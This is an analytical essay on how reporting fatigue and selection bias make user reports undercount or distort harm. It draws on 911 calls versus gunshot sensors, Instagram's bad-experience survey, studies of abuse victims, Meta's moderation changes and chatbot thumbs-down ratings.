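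An AI company could make the same mistake if it assigned investigators to scams, harassment and self-harm according to the previous month's cases, because the investigators would search least where users had tired of reporting. The model is much simpler than a real company, though. It doesn't include anything like a classifier that scans every conversation regardless of where investigators are assigned, and such a classifier would weaken the loop.

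### The dispute over emergency calls in Milwaukee

Researchers have argued for years about whether people stop calling the police after a scandal, and Milwaukee shows why they cannot settle the question by counting calls alone. In October 2004, white off-duty police officers there beat Frank Jude, an unarmed black man. The public learned of the beating from a front-page newspaper story on 6 February 2005.

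Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk, in *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community*, compared crime-related calls to 911, the US emergency number, before and after the story. They fitted a trend to weekly calls from 596 small neighbourhoods, adjusting for season and recorded crime. They estimated that the city received about 22,200 fewer calls over more than a year, with over half of the drop in black neighbourhoods.

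*Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?* (Zoorob, 2020) found that this result depended on one unusual week at the end of the data, 47 weeks after the story. The original model fitted a curve to the period after the story, and an extreme final point can shift much of such a curve. Without that week, the same analysis showed no statistically significant fall in calls. Methods that gave less weight to weeks further from the story also found no decline, and a plot of the raw data showed steady calls around the time of the story.

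In their reply, *Evidence of the Effect of Police Violence on Citizen Crime Reporting*, Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2020) accepted that the raw number of calls did not appear to fall. But they pointed out that the story came out in February, when crime is low. Crime then rose with the temperature while calls stayed fairly flat, which suggested that people were reporting a smaller share of crimes. After removing the unusual week and adjusting for temperature, they still found a decline, but calls returned to their expected level after a few months, sooner than they had first estimated.

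The disagreement is therefore about how many calls to expect when crime is changing. A steady number of calls indicates steady reporting only if crime is also steady. Desmond and colleagues tried to adjust for changes in crime by using recorded crime, but police learn of much crime from the public. If people stop calling, some crimes never enter the records, and the fall in reporting looks smaller than it is. A better test would use a measure of crime that does not depend on people calling the police.

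### Comparing emergency calls with gunshots

Gunshot sensors provide such a measure. These are microphones on buildings that detect gunfire and locate it by comparing when the sound reaches each one. *Community Engagement with Law Enforcement after High-Profile Acts of Police Violence* (Ang, Bencsik and colleagues, 2025) compared the sensors' records with 911 calls in 13 US cities before and after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd on 25 May 2020.

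The study used 12.1 million calls and 55,523 detected gunshots from 2020, all from neighbourhoods with sensors. It excluded New Year's Eve, New Year's Day and the Fourth of July, when fireworks might have registered as gunshots. Its main measure was the number of police-related 911 calls, on any subject, per detected gunshot.

In the weeks after the murder, calls fell by nearly 25% while detected shots more than doubled. The ratio of calls to shots dropped by over 50% and stayed low for the rest of the year. Anyone who judged crime by total calls would have concluded that these neighbourhoods were becoming safer.

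To check that the drop was unusual, Ang and colleagues repeated the calculation for 1,000 randomly chosen earlier dates. Only 3.1% of those dates showed a fall as large. The result also held when they adjusted for the time people spent at home during the pandemic and for seasonal patterns from the year before.

In survey data from early 2020, cities where more people viewed the police unfavourably had fewer calls per shot, but about as many calls per resident as other cities. This estimate is imprecise because it covers only 11 cities. Within cities, calls per shot also fell in weeks when opinion of the police worsened, while the number of calls barely changed.

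Evaluations have found that the sensors detect over 80% of gunshots, but they can also register fireworks, helicopters and backfiring cars as gunshots. Fireworks were common in the summer of 2020 and could have exaggerated the rise in detected shots. To check this, the researchers replaced detected shots with the number of people killed or injured by gunfire, and the ratio fell even more, by about 75%.

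A more serious weakness is that the ratio can fall even when people are just as willing to call. There were around 150 calls of all kinds for each detected shot, but only about one that mentioned gunfire. If shots doubled while everything else, including willingness to call, stayed the same, total calls would rise by less than 1% and the ratio would fall by almost half. The headline figure of over 50% therefore can't be read as the fall in people's willingness to call.

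Comparing gunfire calls with gunshots avoids this problem. That ratio fell by 22%, which is a large change but less than half the headline figure. The estimate is also uncertain, because cities label their calls differently and the researchers had to identify gunfire calls from short descriptions.

Gunfire calls also rose for about four weeks during the protests that followed the murder, then dropped quickly and stayed down. Dale Lehman had noticed the increase in an earlier draft covering eight cities. In his comments in the blog post *Police violence reduces civilian cooperation and engagement with law enforcement*, Lehman warned that a ratio is hard to interpret when both of its parts are changing and asked for a breakdown by type of call. The surge in gunfire initially showed up in calls about gunfire but not in total calls. This is a reason for AI companies to track each type of harm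 separately, since a fall in common complaints could outweigh a rise in rare and serious ones in the total.

Small counts also make the ratio less reliable. The *Online Appendix to “Community Engagement with Law Enforcement”* by Ang, Bencsik and colleagues shows that the ratio dropped in nearly all of the cities, but the trend was unclear in Glendale and San Diego. San Diego's sensors covered a small area and in 15% of weeks detected at most one shot, so a single extra shot could change the ratio dramatically. A company would have the same problem with a harm that it detected only a few times a week.

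*Changes in public–police cooperation following the murder of George Floyd* (Brantingham, Mohler and MacDonald, 2022) covers the same period but uses only data on calls, and it reached different conclusions. It found that calls about violence, property crime and disorder increased in New York, while calls about disorder fell in Los Angeles. Both changes were short-lived.

New York was also one of the 13 cities in the gunshot study, where its ratio of calls to shots fell by nearly half. Both results can be true, because people may call more often and still report a smaller share of crime if crime rises faster than calls do. The studies also counted different calls. Brantingham and colleagues covered the whole city but only certain offences.

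### Why people stopped calling

The murder of George Floyd was a sudden public event that damaged trust in the police, unlike a slow loss of patience with unanswered reports. Ang and colleagues found that response times changed little after the murder in Cincinnati, New York and Richmond, the three cities where they had this data, so slower service is unlikely to explain why people there called less. Many of those who stopped calling may never have had a report ignored, so the fall in reporting is not clear evidence of reporting fatigue.

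Mikdash and Zaiour (2023) also measured crime and reporting separately after police shootings and found no sign that police became less active nearby. An earlier version of their study covered less publicised killings in Minneapolis. Detected gunfire rose by 3–6% on the affected blocks, while the number of calls stayed the same. The effect was much smaller than the one after Floyd's murder, perhaps because far fewer people had heard of these killings.

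Among 8,287 incidents from 2020 in a national survey of crime victims, the share left unreported mainly because victims distrusted the police was 1.6 percentage points higher after May, against an average of 12.8%. The share left unreported because the matter was private or minor did not clearly change. This supports mistrust as a cause, but the increase is modest compared with the drop in calls per shot.

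"Mistrust" in this analysis also covered several beliefs. Some victims thought the police would be biased or would harass them. Others thought officers would not consider the crime important, would arrive late or would do a poor job. This second group expected a poor response, as do people who don't bother to report potholes and offensive posts. The published figures combine these answers, so they don't show how much of the increase came from fear and how much from a belief that calling was pointless.

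An AI company could suffer a similar loss of trust after a scandal, such as news that staff had ignored warnings about a dangerous user. People who had never sent a report might then decide not to bother, and the number of reports could fall within days instead of gradually. Users might instead report more because the news had made them look out for harm.

The gunshot study shows that an independent measure can be useful without being complete. A sensor that always misses one shot in five will record 80 out of 100 shots and 160 out of 200, so it still shows that gunfire has doubled. This works only if the sensor's error rate stays the same when people become less willing to report. A company that used a classifier in place of the sensors would have to watch for changes in the classifier's error rate, because an update could change the number of incidents it detects even if users encountered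 the same amount of harm.

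## How much harm on social platforms goes unreported, and whose

Social platforms can't count most kinds of abuse directly, as sensors count gunshots, but they can ask a random sample of users what happened to them and compare the answers with the number of reports. A survey Instagram ran in 2021 suggests that very few people report the things that upset them, and smaller studies of abuse victims suggest that those who do report differ from those who don't.

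### Instagram's survey of bad experiences

Instagram asked almost 240,000 users about 22 kinds of problem between 27 June and 8 July 2021, according to CCDH's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*. The results appear in Instagram's *Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF) Survey*, slides that became public through a court filing in January 2024. Each user answered questions about five randomly chosen problems, and 51.6% said at least one had happened to them in the past seven days.

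Arturo Béjar, who led Facebook's work on user safety until 2015 and later advised Instagram, compared this result with the number of reports. In an October 2021 email to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), he wrote that 51% of Instagram users had a bad or harmful experience in a week, that 1% of those users reported it, and that 2% of those who reported it got the content taken down. Béjar included the email in his *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* and repeated the figures to a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023).

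| What happened in a week | Share | People per million users |
|---|---|---|
| Had a bad experience | 51% of users | 510,000 |
| Reported it | 1% of those | 5,100 |
| Got the content removed | 2% of those | 102 |

On these figures, about 505,000 of every million users had a bad experience and did not report it. Only one in 5,000 people with a bad experience got anything removed.

The share of incidents reported was probably lower still. CCDH notes that users who encountered hate speech, self-harm content or unwanted sexual advances did so an average of three or four times in the week. If the same was true of other problems, and each person who reported did so once, Instagram received a report for about 0.3% of incidents.

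Some of the 22 problems, such as seeing too many adverts, the app crashing and too few people seeing one's posts, are not harmful in the usual sense and do not call for an abuse report. However, the survey asked each person about only five problems, so it also missed some people whose bad experience was among the others.

The results for single harms avoid both problems. In the survey, 11.9% of users had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, or 119,000 per million. Even if all 5,100 reports had been about such advances, more than 95% of recipients would not have reported them. Béjar does not explain in his email where the 1% came from, so the true reporting rate may have been different. But even if it was five times as high, the total number of reports, of any kind, would have been less than a quarter of the number of people who received unwanted advances.

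### Meta's reply

Meta questioned how much the survey could show. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the survey did not precisely define an unwanted advance and that Meta acted on both surveys and its own estimates of rule-breaking content, according to afridaynews' copy of *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023). Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a March 2025 deposition quoted in Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026).

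One of the numbers in Béjar's email was wrong, which supports their caution. He told Zuckerberg that 24.4% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted advances in the past week, but the correct figure was 13%. The survey asked for people's ages at the end, and the table Béjar used covered only those who had already said they'd had a bad experience. About 54% of that age group had said so, and 24.4% of 54% is roughly 13%. The mistake did not affect the figures for users of all ages.

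Meta preferred to measure prevalence, the share of content views that are of harmful content. In 2021 an executive put hate speech at 0.05% of what people viewed on Facebook, while 25.3% of Instagram users in the survey had seen hate in the past week. The two figures could both be right. If 0.05% of views were of hateful posts and these were spread evenly, someone who saw 600 posts in a week would have about a 26% chance of seeing at least one.

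Another objection is that a bad experience does not always break the rules. Béjar gave the example of a comment telling his 16-year-old daughter to get back to the kitchen, which upset her but was, in his view, far from a violation. Before 2015, his team at Facebook found that well over 90% of the problems people reported did not technically break company policy. If Instagram was similar, fewer than 510 of the 5,100 reports in the table were about content that its rules allowed reviewers to remove. The low removal rate could therefore reflect narrow rules as well as mistakes by reviewers.

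This objection matters less for the reporting rate, because a company that wants to know how much its product hurts people needs to hear about upsetting content whether or not that content breaks a rule.

The figures show a large gap between harm and reports, but not that a sense of futility caused it. The most common response to a bad experience was to block or mute the account, followed by closing the app. Someone who blocks a harasser may feel the problem is solved. Others could not find a suitable reporting option. As late as September 2023, Béjar knew of no way for a teenager to tell Instagram that a conversation contained unwanted sexual advances.

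### What victims say about their reasons

Amnesty International's *Twitter Scorecard* (2021) reports an online survey of 500 American women who used Twitter, in which 100% of the frequent users who had not reported abuse said that doing so was "not worth the effort". The Star's *Women don't flag Twitter abuse* applied this result to every woman who had not reported abuse, not only frequent users.

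The 100% probably represents about a dozen people. Amnesty does not give the number, but its other results set an upper limit. Abuse had affected 23% of the whole sample, 40% of the women who used Twitter several times a day and 13% of those who used it least. Given those rates, the most active group can have included no more than about 37% of the sample, or 185 women. At that maximum, about 74 of them would have experienced abuse, and since 84% of those affected had reported it, about 12 would not have.

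Amnesty describes the subgroup as women who used Twitter "numerous times a week", which does not quite match any group in its other results. If it meant women who used Twitter a few times a week, the same calculation gives at most 20 women. Both limits assume that only women who had experienced abuse answered the question.

A unanimous answer from so few people is weak evidence about everyone else. If only 80% of such women thought reporting was not worth the effort, a random sample of 12 would still be unanimous about 7% of the time.

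The answer is also ambiguous. In the model of reporting described earlier, a woman might expect Twitter to do nothing (low P), think the abuse too minor to bother with (low B) or find the form too long (high C).

Among women who had been abused, the share who had reported abuse ranged from 60% of the least active users to 84% of the most active. These figures are far higher than Béjar's 1%, but they measure different things. Amnesty asked women whether they had reported abuse and didn't limit the question to one week, while Béjar's figure covers every kind of bad experience in a single week. A woman who had reported only one in fifty abusive tweets could still have answered yes.

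Amnesty's interviews show more clearly why people stop reporting. It spoke to six women with public profiles whom it had also interviewed for a 2018 report. Erin Matson, a reproductive rights advocate, had stopped reporting. She said: "I used to report tweets and it never came to anything". Another advocate, Renee Bracey Sherman, had also given up, after Twitter took months to respond and almost always found no violation. Both are direct accounts of reporting fatigue. A third woman, Pamela Merritt, was more positive and partly credited reporting, blocking and muting for a fall in the threats she received.

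PEN America's *Shouting into the Void*, written with the technology nonprofit Meedan, draws on interviews with nearly two dozen writers, journalists, creators and experts. Azmina Dhrodia, a specialist in technology and human rights, predicted that people will stop reporting if they feel they are wasting their time. The writer Jaclyn Friedman felt that her reports went into a void, but she kept sending them because not reporting seemed even worse. Her case shows that frustrated users do not always stop reporting.

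Interviewees also described how much work reporting took. Few platforms had a way to report coordinated harassment, so a target might have to report hundreds of messages one at a time. Twitter and Twitch did not let people look up the reports they had filed. One researcher had to go back to a harasser's page to learn that Instagram had suspended the account. Some people may therefore have concluded that reporting was futile when it had worked.

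Both sets of interviews leaned towards people with a lot to say about online abuse. *Victim-Centred Abuse Investigations and Defenses for Social Media Platforms* (Hakami, Shafin and colleagues, 2025) gives a different picture of people's reasons, based on a survey of 230 students at a US university that mainly serves minority groups. Of the 116 who had experienced online abuse, 65 had reported it to a platform and 51 had not.

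| Reason for not reporting | Students | Share of the 51 |
|---|---|---|
| The abuse was not severe | 20 | 39% |
| They were used to it | 15 | 29% |
| They did not know they could report it | 9 | 18% |
| They could not report it anonymously | 7 | 14% |

This list does not include futility, but the second reason may partly reflect it, because people can get used to abuse when nobody acts on it. If students had to choose from fixed answers, those who thought reporting was useless may also have picked the nearest alternative. In follow-up interviews with 15 students, some said they often did not report abuse because earlier attempts had been frustrating. None of the gamers who had reported abuse had heard back from the platform.

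Béjar's earlier work at Facebook suggests that the design of the form matters too. His team built a series of questions to help teenagers deal with bullying and harassment, but only 11% of 13- and 14-year-olds completed the first version. The team then rewrote the questions in language developed with teenagers and offered help suited to the problem. The final version had more steps, yet 82% completed it. Béjar helped build the tool and describes no control group in his testimony, but the result suggests that people will make more effort if they get something useful in return.

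These studies show that some people stop reporting because nothing happens, but not how many. The students' most common reason for not reporting was that the abuse had not seemed serious. This probably applies to chatbots too, since a user who gets an offensive answer can close the conversation and forget about it.

### Whose reports are missing

The student survey suggests that some victims are more likely to report abuse than others, so a company's reports can misrepresent who is being harmed as well as undercount the harm. Among those who had experienced abuse, 74% of women (17 of 23) had reported it, compared with 48% of men (42 of 87). Women were therefore 21% of the victims in these two groups but 29% of those who reported. A platform that used reports to estimate who was being abused would have overestimated women's share.

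In this survey, students who said the abuse had affected them badly were more likely to have reported it than those who said it had little or no effect (11 of 19, or 58%, compared with 44%). But if two of those 11 had not reported it, the difference would have almost vanished. The sample was also three-quarters male and came from a single university, so these results can't be applied to users in general.

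Hakami and colleagues found no significant link between race and how students responded to abuse, but they cite earlier research in which Black women and femmes in the US often avoided reporting racist and sexist harassment because they thought it would do no good. In another study, South Asian women hesitated to report abuse because platforms did not understand the local context. A group with little faith in a platform may suffer a lot of abuse and still send few reports.

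*Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (2025), by Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues, draws on interviews with 13 people in the US whose intimate images others had created, shared or threatened to share without consent. They had strong reasons to report the abuse, but many met with silence, delay or a reply that nothing had broken the rules. Some who suffered the same abuse again chose not to report it.

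Reporting could also make things worse for them. As a teenager, one participant reported someone on Discord, a chat service, for asking her for sexual images, and moderators banned her for "teen self-endangerment". When she later reported to Reddit, she left out part of what had happened because she feared another ban, so Reddit counted the report without learning the full harm.

Platforms also made it hard for victims to both protect themselves and report. The same participant found that blocking and unblocking the perpetrator on Reddit stopped her from reporting him, and that deleting distressing messages on Discord removed the evidence she needed. Another had to find and photograph their stolen images again each time they asked Google to remove them. In the model, C is very high for these victims, even though they have the most to gain.

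Victims with more resources had a better chance of being heard. Platforms responded much faster to lawyers, but only a few participants had one. Others asked friends to send extra reports, which was easier for a victim of a fake account with no nude pictures than for one who would have had to show friends the abuse.

The categories on the forms distort the record further. One participant faced impersonation, harassment and the misuse of sexual photos at once, but could choose only one category on the form. They searched online for the option most likely to get a response. If other victims do the same, a rise in impersonation reports might mean only that people have heard that those reports get a response. AI companies that offer a fixed list of reasons could have the same problem.

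Qiwei and colleagues recruited only people who had at least begun to report, and they acknowledge that this leaves out victims who gave up earlier. Their study therefore probably understates how many people the process deters. It also found that many victims eventually left the platforms where they had been abused. Once they leave, they file no more reports there, and a later survey of current users would miss them too.

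AI companies have even more trouble hearing from some victims. For example, a person shown in an AI-generated sexual image may not know which company's model produced it.

### When reports overstate harm

Report counts can also exaggerate harm. The participant whose stolen images kept reappearing completed Google's removal form four to six times, often every two or three days. Another asked 10 or 15 friends to report a fake Instagram account and reported it every day until it came down. Each report was genuine, but a simple total would have made one case look like dozens.

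A group can also harm someone they dislike by reporting that person's posts in bulk, hoping a platform will remove the posts or suspend the account. Even a small group could distort the total. If 50 people each reported 20 posts a day for a week, they would send 7,000 reports, more than the 5,100 people per million users who reported a bad experience in Béjar's figures.

A company can detect some abuse of its reporting system by counting how many different people report and how many different posts they report. But when many people report a single account in a short time, they could be friends helping a victim or a gang attacking one, and only someone who looks at the account can tell which.

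A few very active people, like the FixMyStreet user who sent 2,108 reports, can distort the total number of reports without any bad intent. If the most active reporters care mainly about one kind of problem, that problem will look more common than it is. If one of them tires of reporting, the total may drop sharply even though nobody else has changed their behaviour.

Fear of false reports can also deter genuine ones. One student told Hakami and colleagues that people think twice about reporting because they might get banned themselves. The researchers propose that platforms could discourage misuse by charging a fee for each report and refunding it if reviewers confirm the abuse, possibly with exemptions for users such as minors. The fee would make a campaign of false reports expensive, but it would also deter victims who doubt that reviewers will believe them. The interviews with victims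 of intimate-image abuse suggest that such doubts are often justified.

False reports and missing reports can cancel out in a total. A company might receive about as many reports as there were harmful posts, but from the wrong people and about the wrong posts. Private chatbot conversations are fairly safe from mass reporting because strangers cannot see them, but a campaign could target a shared conversation or a published GPT.

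### Meta's decision to wait for reports

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would act on less severe violations only after a user reported them, while continuing to look for the most serious ones itself. Meta wanted to remove fewer posts by mistake, but the change also made its removals depend much more on users' willingness to report.

An invented example shows how much difference this could make. Suppose users post 1,000 minor violations, automated scanning finds 600 of them, and users report 10% of the rest. Meta removes everything that it finds or users report. The table compares this with a system that relies on reports alone.

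| | Scanning and reports | Reports only |
|---|---|---|
| Removals if users report 10% | 640 | 100 |
| Removals if users report 5% | 620 | 50 |
| Effect of the drop in reporting | −3% | −50% |

With scanning in place, reporting fatigue barely affects removals. Without it, removals drop as fast as reports do.

As expected, Meta's first figures after the change show that it took action on less content in many policy areas and found a smaller share of that content before a user reported it (*Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025*, 2025). Meta said it would continue to hide bullying and some other harmful content from teenagers without waiting for a report.

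EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reported that removals fell by up to 50% and mistaken removals fell by half. In any area where both fell by half, the proportion of removals that were mistaken would not have changed, and Meta would have made fewer mistakes only because it removed less.

Meta also said that the amount of rule-breaking content had stayed largely the same in most areas. If this is a prevalence estimate, reporting fatigue cannot distort it. But Meta had loosened its rules on hate speech at the same time. Posts that the new rules allow no longer count as violations, so users could have seen more hate without the figure changing.

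Later figures from Meta don't show how many violations stayed up. Social Media Today quoted the company as saying that it removed less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of items people posted in the third quarter of 2025, and wrongly removed less than 0.1%. The second limit would allow for hundreds of millions of mistakes. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the company would publish these reports every six months instead of every quarter from 2026, which will make gradual changes harder for outsiders to follow.

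Three advocacy groups that opposed the changes surveyed users instead. UltraViolet's *New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms* (2025) puts the sample at 7,000 active users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads, mostly women and LGBTQ people. The cover of the full report, *More Hate, Fewer Protections*, by Sherman, Toledo and Garfield (2025), gives the number as "over 5,000". According to GLAAD, one of the three groups, 72% of respondents saw more hate against protected groups, 92% felt less protected from harmful content and over a quarter said they had been targeted directly. One respondent said that death threats stayed up even after people reported them.

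The survey cannot show how much harm increased, because it asked people to judge a change from memory after months of news coverage of the new policy. According to 404 Media's *Meta users feel less safe since it weakened hateful conduct policy*, the respondents belonged to groups that hate speech often targets and their average age was 50, so they were not a cross-section of Meta's users. Their answers still indicate what the people most exposed to hate were experiencing, which an average across all views can hide.

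Meta declined to comment on the survey, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Harmful content surges on Meta platforms after policy rollbacks, report says*. Meta's figures and the survey could both be right if hate has become more common for the people it targets but remains a tiny share of what billions of users see. To find out whether the new policy works, Meta would need to measure what share of minor violations users report and whether that share is falling.

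A test in early 2026 suggests why user reporting might fall. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, used Instagram's ordinary reporting system to report 150 accounts and 103 posts that it linked to white supremacist networks, terrorist organisations and sellers of Nazi merchandise. Instagram removed 11 accounts and eight posts, or 7.5% of the total, according to Israel National News. The ADL itself chose the material and judged that it broke the rules, and it did not run the same test before the policy changed, so the result does not show that Instagram had become less responsive. But in 20 cases Instagram replied that it did not have the capacity to review the report. A user who gets that answer has little reason to report again, even though Meta now relies on users to find minor violations.

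## What thumbs-down ratings capture and miss

Explicit ratings of chatbot answers mix complaints about harm with ordinary annoyance. A user may tap thumbs-down only because an answer was too long, whereas someone who reports an abusive post has usually decided that it is harmful and that the platform should act.

Users may tire less quickly of rating answers than of filing reports, because a tap takes almost no effort and people who expect no reply are less likely to feel ignored. But users also gain little from rating, because one tap among millions will rarely change the answers they get, and it may not take much to make them stop.

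### What people mean by a thumbs-down

Meta published an unusually detailed breakdown of thumbs-down ratings for BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot it opened to the public in 2022. Users who pressed thumbs-down chose a reason from a menu. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that, between August and November 2022, users who agreed to share their data gave a thumbs-down to 2.2% of the bot's messages. They called 1.04% of messages nonsensical and 0.85% off topic, but only 0.1% inappropriate.

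Complaints about inappropriate content therefore made up about one in 22 of the total. If they had doubled and nothing else had changed, the total would have risen by less than 5%, and an equally small drop in people's willingness to rate would have cancelled out the rise.

An earlier paper on the same chatbot, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), shows how the overall thumbs-down rate can hide a difference in harm. Users gave a thumbs-down to about 3.2% of messages from the smaller of two models and 3.0% from the larger, but they marked 0.04% of the smaller model's messages as rude or inappropriate, compared with 0.16% of the larger model's. The two models may have had different users, which could explain some of the gap.

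A single thumbs-down is fairly good evidence that something is wrong with an answer. Meta paid crowdworkers to check users' ratings of the smaller model's answers, and they agreed with 79% of the dislikes and 70% of the likes.

The chatbots of 2026 are much stronger than BlenderBot 3 and probably produce less nonsense, so harm may make up a different share of their thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI and Google do not seem to have published how often people choose the safety options in their own menus.

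### How often people rate answers

Figures from BlenderBot 3 and three other products suggest that most answers get no rating. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) covers Cider Chat, a coding assistant that Google's developers use. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts the heart reactions that people gave to Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of ChatGPT conversations in which the user criticised or corrected an answer in writing.

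| Product | Type of feedback | How often people gave it |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 4.8% of messages, 19% of conversations |
| Cider Chat | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 0.6% of turns, 2% of conversations |
| Meta AI | Heart | 0.1% of messages |
| ChatGPT | Written comment in the chat | 3.9% of conversations |

The drop from 4.8% in 2022 to 0.6% in 2025 is not evidence of fatigue, because the figures come from different products. Meta built BlenderBot 3 to learn from feedback, while the Cider Chat figure comes from 372 people using a tool at work over nine weeks. The Meta AI figure leaves out thumbs ratings, and users have to press and hold a message to leave a heart.

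Product design also affects how much feedback people give. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues asked 20 people to do one task with ordinary ChatGPT and another with a version that helped them give feedback. People gave more and better feedback with the second version. A company that redesigned its rating button could therefore see the number of ratings change even if the quality of the answers stayed the same.

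### No study isolates rating fatigue

No published study appears to show whether people rate less after their earlier ratings seem to have achieved nothing. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same users over time and know how many bad answers each of them saw. Ideally, they would also randomly choose which users heard back from the company.

The closest evidence is a May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users, reported in *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024). Of the 152 people who had sent OpenAI written comments through the rating feature, only 17 (11%) received any follow-up. Even so, 79% of all respondents said they were likely to give feedback again. Among 78 people who had never used the feedback features, the most common reason was not knowing about them, and only one chose the answer that feedback would not lead to improvements.

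These answers suggest that a sense of futility was rare, but they are weak evidence against fatigue. ChatGPT was six months old, so few people had had time to tire of rating it. The 78 had never used the feedback features. The 79% includes people who had never written a comment that could go unanswered, and it measures intentions rather than later behavior.

The sample was also unusually willing to give feedback. Cooper and Zafiroglu looked for people who had given it before, and they warn that their respondents do not represent ChatGPT users in general. About three quarters had used the thumbs buttons, and just over half of those said they did so at least every second time they used ChatGPT. People who had tried rating and given up were probably less likely to answer a survey about it.

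The survey did find that daily users were more likely than occasional users to have rated an answer. The association was weak, and it doesn't show that people become more willing to rate with experience, because daily users have more chances to do so. Someone who rates one answer in 100 has about a 10% chance of having rated at least one after reading ten answers, and a 99% chance after reading 500. A daily user could therefore grow tired of rating and still be more likely than an occasional user to have done it at least once.

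### Why ratings alone cannot reveal quality

Even if users never tired of rating answers, the average rating could be far from the average quality of the answers. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, use three terms to explain why. *True quality* is whether a person would find an answer satisfactory, even if nobody rates it. *Selection* is whether the user rates the answer. *Polarity* is whether that rating is a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.

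A company wants to know the quality of all its answers, but it sees a thumbs-up or thumbs-down only for the few that users choose to rate. The simplest estimate, which Morandi and Viswanathan call naive, is the share of ratings that are thumbs-up. It is accurate if satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate. If dissatisfied users rate more often, the ratings are missing not at random, and the product looks worse than it is.

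The BlenderBot 3 data suggest that this happens with real users. About 95% of messages were unrated, and crowdworkers judged about 82% of those to be good. Only 54% of the ratings users gave were thumbs-up. Crowdworkers may have been easier to please than the people having the conversation, which could explain some of this gap.

Morandi and Viswanathan give a more dramatic example, a chatbot in commercial use whose quality was 34% according to user ratings and 83% according to a corrected estimate. Both figures come from a 2025 document in which Morandi and another colleague described the correction method. To produce that gap, dissatisfied users would have to rate more than nine times as often as satisfied ones. That is possible, but there is reason to doubt the 83%, which is an estimate and not a count of good answers. In a simulation in the 2026 paper, where the right answer was known,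 the core method from the 2025 document was wrong by 26 percentage points.

The difficulty is that a company has two numbers and needs three. It knows what share of all answers received a thumbs-up and what share received a thumbs-down. If polarity always matches quality, then:

thumbs-up share = q × a

thumbs-down share = (1 − q) × b

Here q is the share of answers that are good, a is the chance that a satisfied user rates an answer, and b is the chance that a dissatisfied user does. Many combinations of q, a and b give the same shares of thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Suppose 100,000 answers receive 1,000 thumbs-up and 2,000 thumbs-down. Each row of the table fits those numbers exactly.

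| Good answers (q) | Satisfied users who rate (a) | Dissatisfied users who rate (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25% | 10% |
| 50% | 2% | 4% |
| 33% | 3% | 3% |

The chatbot's answers could be good four times in five or one time in three. More ratings would not help, because ten times as many in the same proportions would fit the same three rows. The company needs to learn something about a or b from another source, or have someone judge a random sample of the answers.

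### Testing a correction

Morandi and Viswanathan propose sorting conversations by topic, estimating quality within each topic, and weighting each topic by its share of all conversations instead of its share of the ratings. If people rate coding answers far more often than recipes, for example, this correction stops coding from dominating the average. It does not correct for dissatisfied users rating more often than satisfied ones within a topic.

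The model uses rough assumptions, or priors, about how people use the rating button. It starts with satisfied users rating about 7% of answers and dissatisfied users being about 2.5 times as likely to rate. Both figures can change to fit the data. The model makes no strong assumption about the quality of the answers.

They tested this on a public set of chatbot answers that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, had scored from 1 to 10. They counted scores of 7 or more as good, which included 62.5% of the answers. They then hid the scores and simulated users who rated a minority of the answers, with dissatisfied users more likely to rate. In the main test, dissatisfied users in each topic were between one and ten times as likely to rate as satisfied ones.

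The table shows how far three estimates were from the truth, in percentage points, as they raised the upper limit on that ratio.

| Upper limit | Naive estimate | Topics only | Topics and priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 2.5 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 26.1 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 32.8 | 12.9 |

According to the paper's abstract, the naive estimate was off by 25 to 43 points across these tests. The detailed results give 2.5 points for the first test, so the 25 may be a misplaced decimal point. With priors, the error was between 4 and 13 points. In the main test, the four models without priors were off by 22 to 33 points. Three of them underestimated quality, and the fourth put it far too high, at 85%.

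The correction is valuable when dissatisfied users rate much more often than other users. When both groups rated equally often, the priors made the estimate worse than the naive one, because the model corrected for a bias that wasn't there. A company would need some idea of the bias before deciding whether to correct for it.

The estimates were also imprecise. In 50 repeats of the main test, the model's 95% range always included the true value, but it was typically about 40 points wide. In one case it ran from 38% to 72%. With ranges this wide, a company would miss most month-to-month changes in quality.

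The simulation probably also overstates how well the method works. Its satisfied users rated between 2% and 12% of answers depending on the topic, and the prior started at exactly the average, 7%. About 17% of all simulated answers received a rating, compared with 0.6% of turns in Cider Chat. Simulated users who rated an answer always gave good ones a thumbs-up and bad ones a thumbs-down, while BlenderBot 3's crowdworkers disagreed with between a fifth and a third of real ratings.

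### How ratings can overstate harm and hide its growth

Dissatisfied users rate more often, so ratings tend to make a product look worse than it is at any one time. Fatigue can also hide an increase in harm over time, as it can with reports, and both errors can affect the same figures.

In this invented example, bad answers rise from 10% to 15% of all answers. The second year appears twice, once assuming that only dissatisfied users tire of rating and once assuming that all users do.

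| Per 100,000 answers | First year | Second year, dissatisfied users tire | Second year, everyone tires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 10,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Dissatisfied users who rate | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Satisfied users who rate | 1% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Thumbs-down | 500 | 375 | 375 |
| Thumbs-up | 900 | 850 | 425 |
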